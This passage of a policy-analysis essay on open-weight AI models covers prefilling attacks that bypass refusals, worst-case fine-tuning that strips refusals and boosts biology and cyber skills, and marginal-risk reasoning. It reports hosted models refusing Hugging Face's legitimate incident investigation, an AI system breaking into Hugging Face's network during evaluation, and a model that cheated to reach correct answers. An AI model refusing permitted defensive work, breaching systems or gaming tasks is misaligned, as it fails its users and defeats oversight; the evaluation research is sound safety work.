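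### When the model refuses nothing

The easiest-route argument has the awkward consequence that prefilling makes no difference when a model would answer a harmful request anyway, because the easiest route is then to ask.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, seems to be an example. The non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive-cyber tasks and biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. People didn't need prefilling to get GLM-5.2's help with these tasks, so fixing that weakness would not have reduced the help they could get.

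However, GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests on downloaded weights, so Z.ai's own filters couldn't affect the results. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public methods for getting past refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software over many steps. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyber offence when a request isn't openly malicious.

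CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, though much more often than the American ones. SaferAI found no biology refusals, probably because the two groups used different questions. GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, so SaferAI's result doesn't describe the model in general.

GLM-5.3 shows a similar split. Anthropic found that it normally refused harmful requests about as often as Claude models do. But when Irregular, an AI security company, gave the officially released version 13 offensive cyber scenarios, it refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It did so even though Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks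 in controlled tests, researchers say* reported.

There may be a legitimate reason for this. People who defend computer networks attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and a model that refused every such task couldn't help them do it. A developer could decide to allow this work and refuse only requests that reveal a criminal purpose. It isn't clear whether Z.ai made that choice. The Next Web noted that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions.

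That policy would leave a large gap, since a criminal can usually omit the purpose. Prefilling then matters mainly for requests that are obviously harmful, such as one for a threatening letter to a particular person. There is no innocent way to ask for that, so a refusal is an obstacle that prefilling might remove.

To measure the weakness, a developer needs to know how often the model complies with and without prefilling, separately for openly harmful requests and for tasks that could be innocent. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of harmful requests when asked plainly and 95% with prefilling. A report that prefilling "succeeds 95% of the time" would be accurate but misleading, because prefilling added only five percentage points. The larger problem is the 90%, which resistance to prefilling wouldn't change.

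### What is left of the five responses

Of the five ways to account for a known weakness, assuming that the attack works when rating the model's risk is the easiest to defend against the objection. The objection even requires this assumption, because anyone who says that refusals shouldn't count because people can remove them has to rate the model as if it had none, and a model without refusals is at least as compliant as one whose refusals have been bypassed by prefilling. Tse and colleagues' framework has the same requirement, since it allows unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for stripped and maliciously retrained versions as well as for the original. Worst-case fine-tuning is an attempt to solve the separate problem of measuring what such versions could do. A developer can't consistently use the objection to avoid work on prefilling and then count its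 model's refusals as a reason to publish.

Disclosure survives too, because it costs almost nothing, and hosts and businesses that use the unaltered model can act on the information.

A developer that already rates its model as if it never refused has less reason to run a prefilling test, because it doesn't need one to estimate the worst that could happen. It still needs the test to tell hosts how far they can rely on the refusals and to find out whether prefilling is the easiest way around them. It can skip the test for tasks that the model never refuses.

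Reducing a model's weakness to prefilling is worthwhile only in some cases. The benefit is greatest when the model already refuses many requests, other ways around its refusals take much more effort than prefilling, and no convenient copy with the refusals removed is likely to appear soon. A very large model that most people will use through hosts may meet these conditions, but a small model would not if such copies of all its predecessors appeared within days. The small model's hosts might still appreciate more robust refusals. Even when the conditions are met, the benefit against deliberate misuse may last only months, so an improvement that takes little work is easier to justify than a long delay.

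Vulnerability to prefilling is not in itself a reason to withhold a model's weights. Once the weights are published, someone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the developer should publish them only if the model would be acceptable without refusals. Whether it meets that standard doesn't depend on how well it resists prefilling.

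## Testing the model without its maker's protections

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights only if the model would be acceptable without refusals has to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. It can't learn this by testing the product it hosts.

A hosted product combines a model with the protections around it, and an ordinary test measures how well they work together. Suppose, for illustration, a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and the model declines 80% of the rest. Testers who use the product as customers would get answers to 1% of their harmful requests. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so it would answer 20%. If that person also trains away the refusals, it would answer nearly all of them. The 1% figure is accurate for the product but would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to publish the weights. The testers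 would also learn little about how good the answers are, because they would see so few.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models have a larger attack surface, meaning there are more points at which someone can influence a model to make it misbehave. Anyone who downloads the weights can target the model itself as well as its filters.

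### What a suitable test holds fixed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testers of an open-weight model should try a reasonable range of the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it. The company had earlier put this principle to the American government.

Testers should run the weights directly, with no service filters. They should control everything that a person with a downloaded copy controls, including the tools the model can use, the number of attempts it gets and the opening of its reply.

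Testers should also be free to train the model further, even if only on harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that attackers can deliberately use such data to weaken a model's safeguards.

Testers should state what budget and skill they assume an attacker has. "We couldn't make the model dangerous" means little unless readers know who tried and how much they spent. Testers shouldn't assume an unlimited budget, because an attacker with unlimited money could build a new model from scratch, and readers would learn little about the published one. The assumed attacker should be at least as capable as the people the developer is worried about, but should gain something from having the weights.

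The testers will never produce exactly the same version of the model as an attacker, but theirs will still be much closer to the attacker's version than the original model with all its refusals intact.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests, because it covers only the released version. They instead used worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further before release to see how dangerous it could be made. They tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and concentrated on biology and cybersecurity.

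Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, say, seven figures in dollars, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. So the attacker may be closer to building such a model than this description suggests, and is probably held back more by a lack of expertise than by a lack of money.

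The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a general science test. They then improved its abilities in each field with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. They used the same training system that OpenAI used for its own reasoning models.

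For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions. They added practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts.

They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, in a version trained not to refuse, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues report these results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss:

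| Test | What the model had to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to look up | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | find errors in published laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon free response | write long answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
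| TroubleshootingBench | find errors in unpublished protocols from experts' own work | worse | clearly better |

The Gryphon result shows why testing only the released model wasn't enough. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. But on ProtocolQA, which tests for protocol errors, even the fine-tuned version scored below the experts' baseline of 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

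OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training.

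The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven. On the Gryphon questions, OpenAI let its own models browse the web but not the other three, which also received no malicious training. This probably made those three look weaker than they could be and exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. A developer that wants to show its model adds little should err in this direction.

**Cybersecurity.** The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks where the model had to carry out a multi-step attack.

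The training achieved very little. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

This was partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access also helped less than it had in biology. The model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or abandoned a promising approach too soon.

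An attacker can also let the model keep trying. To estimate the percentage of challenges that it would solve at least once in *k* attempts, Wallace and colleagues used the formula

100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way, so each retry is worth less. With an invented *p* of 20%, seven independent attempts would be enough to pass 75%, but if *α* were 0.3 it would take about 440.

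The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. A well-funded group might manage that many on its own computers while searching open-source code for flaws. That many attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### What the outside reviewers could check

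METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

METR (2025) made 17 of these recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judges that OpenAI carried out five of those. For instance, OpenAI added practice on protocol errors and explained what it assumed about attackers.

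The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process". It later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they are.

This is a serious omission because o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, was already close to High. It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. The conclusion about gpt-oss therefore depends heavily on how well the model finds errors in protocols, and on a threshold that outsiders can't examine.

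METR also worked under restrictions. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve its account before publication, and its recommendations had to be ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says it didn't change its conclusions. It did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

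The review was still useful, because without METR's account readers would know much less about how OpenAI reached its conclusion and would probably not have noticed how much depended on ProtocolQA.

### How far the baseline has moved

OpenAI found that gpt-oss added little compared with the open-weight models available in the summer of 2025. It had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study. The two newer models' scores supported the conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, so the timing of a release can affect how the model is judged.

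A year later the competition was much stronger. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Inkling, with several others. The scores below come from that card, except those for gpt-oss, which OpenAI reported in 2025.

| Open-weight model | GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) |
|---|---|---|
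| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% | 14.9% |
| Inkling | 87.2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.8% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.1% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.5% | 40.1% |

These tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the two companies may have run them somewhat differently. The results don't show how much more the newer models could help with a weapon.

The evidence for cybersecurity is more direct. In OpenAI's study, no model could complete any of the five simulated attacks without hints, and OpenAI rated four of the five as easy. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack, though only once in ten attempts. The two exercises aren't equivalent, but the 32-step attack doesn't sound easier than OpenAI's.

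If a developer now reports that its model is no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, it is therefore making a weaker claim than OpenAI made in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels even if no single release added much.

### How Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July, according to the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The next day, the company explained in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) how it had assessed both models.

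The company's internal tests had three parts. The first covered weapons and offensive hacking, including whether the models could apply what they knew in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, through direct requests for harmful content and tasks where the models used tools. The third mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio. Including harmless requests makes sense because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

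Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the rules that the company had set for the model.
- Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, for instance in conversations about suicide or eating disorders, and also tested child safety.
- FAR.AI, the organisation behind the prefilling study of 50 models, tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
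- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise a test.

Finally, the company ran a fine-tuning study to draw out worst-case capabilities. The *Inkling Model Card* mentions versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The card doesn't describe an assumed attacker or state a budget, so readers can't tell whether the study resembled OpenAI's or did little more than remove refusals.

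The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It published this conclusion without any scores for dangerous capabilities. In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison remarked that the model card was short by the standards of American AI companies.

The card does give refusal scores, which show how misleading a single refusal test can be. All nine models in the comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a common refusal test, but between 36.0% and 96.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which uses harder requests. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, but on FORTRESS Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%.

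Thinking Machines Lab also admits that Inkling occasionally complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or worded indirectly. Like Microsoft and NVIDIA, it advises businesses to add their own filters.

Inkling's assessment covered more kinds of harm than the gpt-oss study and involved more outsiders. But OpenAI gave readers far more to dispute. They can object to its assumed attacker, its choice of tests or its treatment of other companies' models, whereas they can only trust or distrust what Thinking Machines Lab says about Inkling's dangerous capabilities. There are good reasons to keep some details of such tests private, but OpenAI published its scores while describing the training only in general terms and withholding the altered weights.

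### RAND's review of 37 model families

Most developers of open-weight models seem to do much less than either company. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed how developers had evaluated the open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026.

They argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" to fill this gap, with four criteria labelled PE1 to PE4. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, one met all four criteria and most met none. RAND's summary, which gives these counts, doesn't define the criteria or name the family that met them all.

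The period the review covers includes gpt-oss but ended before Inkling came out. If the review relied on what developers had disclosed, as reviews like this usually do, some model families may have had better testing than the result suggests. But a hospital choosing an open-weight model, or a government worried about one, also has to rely mostly on what the developer discloses, so an unreported test doesn't help either of them.

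### What a failed attempt leaves open

A successful attempt to make a model dangerous shows that it can be done, but a failed one shows only that the testers didn't manage it with the methods, time and money they had.

Part of the uncertainty is statistical. If a model had a 5% chance of succeeding at a simulated attack on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would still fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have over a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts resemble one another, so the attacker's chances would be lower, but a small test with no successes still can't rule out a real danger.

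More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't help if the testers had trained the model poorly or given it the wrong tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and that they used simple tools. They also didn't try training the model on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out, as an attacker might. They found no sign that this would easily make the model more capable, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the same filtering.

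OpenAI's own training system gave it one big advantage over most attackers. In August 2025, few people outside the leading AI companies could have trained gpt-oss as effectively. But attackers have much more time, because a company's test ends before the release and the weights remain available for years afterward. In those years, training methods improve and computing power gets cheaper.

An attacker may also be able to build on other people's work. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions left out better-resourced groups, and gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and publishes the result. Someone else could then misuse a model they couldn't have made themselves. Casper and colleagues say that open-weight models in general often go through many rounds of modification by different people in different countries. A developer can hardly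 test every version that may result.

The tests are also only an indirect measure of whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI mostly used harmless questions about steps that it considers important bottlenecks. A model might answer these well but be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The questions might also miss some way in which even a low-scoring model could help.

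If OpenAI worked harder on its own model than on the others, it probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added to theirs. The study could still underestimate the absolute risk, because an attacker might be able to bring gpt-oss closer to High than OpenAI did.

Developers could make a negative result more convincing by showing how a model's score changes with effort. A score that is still rising when the testing budget runs out suggests that an attacker with more money would get further, while one that levelled off long before is more reassuring. At METR's urging, OpenAI published such a graph for one biology test, showing that taking the most common of the model's repeated answers didn't improve the score. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one kind of effort and can't show how better training data would have affected the score.

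Nobody yet knows how, in general, a model's safeguards weaken as a motivated attacker puts in more time, data or effort. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists this as an open question.

The tests are still useful. Before OpenAI's study, it was possible that a few million dollars' worth of training would turn gpt-oss into a much better hacker. This is now considerably less likely, because OpenAI made a serious attempt and barely improved the model's score. How much less likely depends on how good the attempt was.

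### Whether a prefilling test still adds anything

Once a developer has trained away a model's refusals and then tried to increase its dangerous abilities, a prefilling test can't add much to the estimate of the worst case, because prefilling can only get a model to use abilities it already has.

Testing the original model with prefilling could still show that the developer's estimate of the worst case was too low. If the original model scored higher than the fine-tuned version, the developer would know that the fine-tuning had damaged the model or hadn't removed all the refusals.

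Prefilling tests are more useful for showing how cheaply someone could get dangerous help. gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tasks, so a prefilling test would have added nothing there. But on the Gryphon biology questions, the released version scored 0 and the fine-tuned version beat the experts. A prefilling test could have shown whether an attacker needed a seven-figure budget to get that improvement or only had to write the opening of the reply.

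The study doesn't answer this, but its results suggest that people could have got much of the same help from gpt-oss without expensive training. Some of the other open-weight models also refused the Gryphon questions, and the researchers got past those refusals without retraining the models. Even with web access, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than these models, within the margin of error.

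Suppose two models both score 60 on a dangerous task after worst-case fine-tuning. With prefilling alone, one scores 55 and the other 10. A developer that looked only at the worst case would rate them equally dangerous. But almost anyone who can run the first model can get nearly its worst-case performance by prefilling, whereas the second has to be fine-tuned first. That difference may last only until somebody publishes a copy of the second model with its protections removed.

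A developer that has already prepared the capability tests can rerun them with prefilling at little extra cost, since prefilling requires no training. For a small developer that can't afford a study like OpenAI's, this may be the most practical way to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The result would be a minimum for what the model could do for an attacker, who could still train it further.

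## Added risk compared with the benefits of release

Suppose a developer tests its model with refusals removed and finds that it would give a fraudster some help. The developer still doesn't know whether to publish the weights, because the fraudster may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Many developers therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and tools.

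### Where the idea comes from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If *R* is the expected harm from misuse, then

marginal risk = *R*(published) − *R*(not published).

If fraud would cost a town £1,000,000 a year without the model and £1,020,000 with it, the marginal risk is £20,000 a year, no matter how many fraudulent letters the model can write.

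Some of the same researchers had already recommended thinking this way in a December 2023 policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. They were responding to a muddled debate. Kapoor and colleagues looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most studies didn't clearly measure what open models added. They thought researchers disagreed partly because they had studied different parts of the problem. A complete analysis, they proposed, has six steps, shown here for a developer worried about letters that trick pensioners into paying false bills:

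1. Specify the threat. Here it comes from people who run a model at home and want convincing letters.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Fraudsters already write such letters themselves.
3. Look at existing defences. Banks question unusual payments, whoever wrote the letter.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk. Would more pensioners lose money, or would the same fraudsters just save an hour?
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
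6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

A test showing that prefilling gets the model to write a fraudulent letter helps with the fourth step but can't complete it, because the letter may be no better than what a fraudster already had.

The definition of marginal risk covers only intentional misuse. It excludes accidents, such as a homework app giving a distressed teenager a harmful answer, so a developer has to consider those separately.

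### How OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab used it

Because OpenAI could do little about gpt-oss after publishing it, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the risk the model would add to existing technology than the company had in earlier releases. They concluded that this added risk was small, based on the model's own capabilities and how it compared with other open-weight models. They acknowledged that test scores leave out other differences between models, such as how easy they are to retrain or how often they hallucinate.

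A model can be highly capable and still add little to what other models can already do. On the multiple-choice test of biological know-how, Zhang puts gpt-oss-120b just 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model, presumably before the worst-case fine-tuning. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. So gpt-oss added almost nothing on this test, mainly because other models were already close to the experts. The models did much worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so their multiple-choice scores don't show that they had an expert's practical skill.

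Thinking Machines Lab relied on the comparison even more. Inkling and Inkling-Small weren't among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Their results were similar to those of other open-weight models in all three parts of the company's internal testing.

Thinking Machines Lab calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its ease of customisation, or its accessibility could make existing harmful abilities easier to use. By the same reasoning, a developer should care if prefilling gets past its model's safeguards unusually easily, since this makes harmful help easier to get even if the model is no more capable than others.

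Besides comparing gpt-oss with other models, OpenAI judged it to be below "High", a level of danger that doesn't depend on what other companies have released. Thinking Machines Lab's published conclusion about Inkling is only a comparison with other models. The company says that a release should depend on how well prepared defenders are, but it gives no level of ability at which it would have kept the weights private.

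### Choosing what to compare with

Suppose a new open-weight model scores 60 on a test of some dangerous skill. How much risk it adds depends heavily on the baseline the developer compares it with.

| Baseline (all numbers invented) | Score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 40 |
| Best open-weight model that runs on a laptop | 45 | 15 |
| Best open-weight model of any size | 58 | 2 |
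| Best closed model, as customers get it | 10 | 50 |
| Best closed model, without safeguards | 75 | −15 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies use marginal risk inconsistently and without a shared baseline, and some compare their models with competitors' models. Most mature safety-critical industries instead check whether the risk that remains after precautions meets a criterion set beforehand.

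The most sensible baseline is the best alternative available to the people in question. For someone with only a laptop, the new model adds 15 points if it runs on the laptop, and nothing if it needs a data centre and no host offers it. For a well-funded group, it adds 2 points. The last row applies only to people who can get past a closed model's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a non-refusing version of o3 as a stand-in for what attackers might achieve by tricking o3 or splitting a harmful task into innocent parts. Some attackers can do this, but the host may notice.

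### When every model has the same weakness

If all open-weight models are vulnerable to prefilling, releasing one more may seem to add no risk from prefilling, because someone who wants to prefill a harmful reply can already do so with Kimi K3.

That is true only if the new model is no more capable than the old ones. As a rough measure of the help an attacker gets, multiply the usefulness of a model's answers by the share of harmful requests it answers. Suppose the best existing model has a usefulness of 50 and the new one 60, and prefilling gets answers to 90% of harmful requests from either. The new model then adds

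0.9 × 60 − 0.9 × 50 = 9.

If the new model answered only 70% of prefilled requests, its total would be 42, less than the old model's 45. People who couldn't retrain the new model would get more from the old one, so the release wouldn't help them until somebody published a copy with the safeguards removed. Resistance to prefilling can therefore reduce marginal risk even when every earlier model lacks it, if the new model is better than its predecessors at something dangerous.

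The objection is correct when other models are equally capable. If there are ten of them, making one resistant stops nobody, because attackers can use the other nine. But every developer can truthfully say this, and then nobody makes their model resistant. Old copies can't be fixed, so resistance helps only once most new models have it and are clearly more capable than the last vulnerable one. A developer that considers only its own next release will never count that benefit. This is another reason to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what the whole field should decide.

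Prefilling also counts as an added risk if the release is compared with hosted models that reject prefilled requests, as newer Claude models do. Open weights give people a way past refusals that they didn't have with those models.

### Small steps that add up

Comparing each model with the last one also lets the baseline level of risk rise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen that compares this to boiling a frog, because the total risk can grow without anyone noticing.

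Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it scores at most 3 points higher than the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills. The best score is now 50, and experts think a model that scores 80 would let novices carry out serious attacks. A new top-scoring open-weight model comes out every six weeks.

| Release (all numbers invented) | Score | Added to the previous leader | Added to the starting point |
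|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 4th | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| 7th | 71 | 3 | 21 |
| 10th | 80 | 3 | 30 |

After about 14 months, open-weight models have reached the level that everyone wanted to avoid, and no developer has broken the rule.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the comparison still describes each developer's choice accurately. The developer of the tenth model can keep the best score at 77 by withholding the model, but can't bring the score back to 50. The world would then lose all the good the model would have done and avoid only the last small increase in the score.

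They can also reply that society doesn't stand still. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as both models and defences improve. Suppose that better defences raise the dangerous score by 2 points with every release. Models then reach it when

50 + 3*n* = 80 + 2*n*,

which gives *n* = 30. That takes about three and a half years instead of 14 months. If defences improved by 3 points per release, models would never reach it.

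The reply about defences is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A company can often fix its software in weeks, but a country can't prepare for a new virus that fast.

A 3-point increase on a test may add more than a small amount of harm, which weakens the argument about the last small step. The step from 77 to 80 takes the model to the level where novices can carry out serious attacks, while the step from 50 to 53 may hardly matter. A proper estimate of marginal risk would include this added harm, which developers would miss if they reported only the small difference in scores.

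The rising baseline is also mainly a problem with releases that surpass existing models, since a model that only matches them doesn't make the next developer's comparison any easier. So a developer that leads the field has the most reason to use a fixed limit alongside the comparison, as OpenAI did. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases has changed the appropriate threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might eventually reach High.

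### What openness is good for

Even a release that adds some risk can be worthwhile if it does enough good.

Open weights let outsiders check a model. Researchers who have the weights can repeat an experiment at any time, but nobody can repeat one on a hosted model after the company retires it. In the FAR.AI study of prefilling, for example, researchers could test 50 models because they could control how each reply began, which they couldn't have done on a service that rejects prefilled requests. People know how common the weakness is largely because developers published their models' weights.

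Much safety research needs the weights too. To understand what happens inside a model, researchers have to look at its internal numbers, which a chat window doesn't show. Safeguards on hosted models can also get in the way of research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that needed a model without filters because it simulated how people behave online, including their abusive comments.

Privacy is another benefit. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to summarise patients' notes, and the notes never leave the building. A law firm or a clinic with a poor internet connection can do the same.

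Releasing weights also spreads control over AI. A company that runs a closed model decides what the model will and won't discuss with its users. Others can adapt an open-weight model, for instance to a language that large companies don't think is worth supporting. If many products depend on one model, they share its faults, much as computers around the world shared the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in their processors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI models usually need. Most of the other countries can't realistically train an advanced model, but people there can download an open-weight one.

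Publishing weights doesn't guarantee all these benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that weights don't reveal what data a developer trained the model on, and some research needs that data. Developers of open-weight models also tend to receive less feedback from users, which can make the models harder to improve.

Developers should judge benefits the same way as risks, by what the release adds. If a model adds little risk because similar models already exist, those models probably provide much of its benefit too. The new model then has to offer something they don't, such as a lower price or better handling of a particular language. Its origin can matter too. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American one like Inkling may be useful to organisations that can't or won't use those.

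### Hugging Face's emergency

In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. The company's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what had happened. They first sent the records to leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

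The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Because they ran it themselves, the passwords and other credentials in the records never left the company.

When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI later said its own models had carried it out while the company was evaluating them. So the attack came from closed models, and an open-weight model was used to investigate it after other closed models refused to help.

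This is probably the best real example of how open weights help defenders. It also complicates the case for sturdier refusals, because GLM-5.2's willingness to do cyber tasks, which looks bad in a safety test, made it useful here. Defenders could retrain a stricter model to remove its refusals, but they would not want to do that in the middle of a break-in.

Hosting companies could solve part of the problem by giving vetted defenders a model that refuses less, though defenders would still have to send the records outside their own network. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

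### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

About a week later, the benefits of open weights became a political issue in Washington. Kimi K3 had just come out and done nearly as well as the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that this prompted technology companies to campaign in defense of open weights. The marketing news site PPC Land adds that Trump administration officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models.

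On 24 July more than 70 companies and organisations published an open letter against prohibiting open weights. By 3 August it had over 270 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the full text and the signatories' names.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and save customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They write that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models aren't automatically safe, because outsiders may be unable to see how these models fail, and that relying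 on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared tools for evaluating models, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

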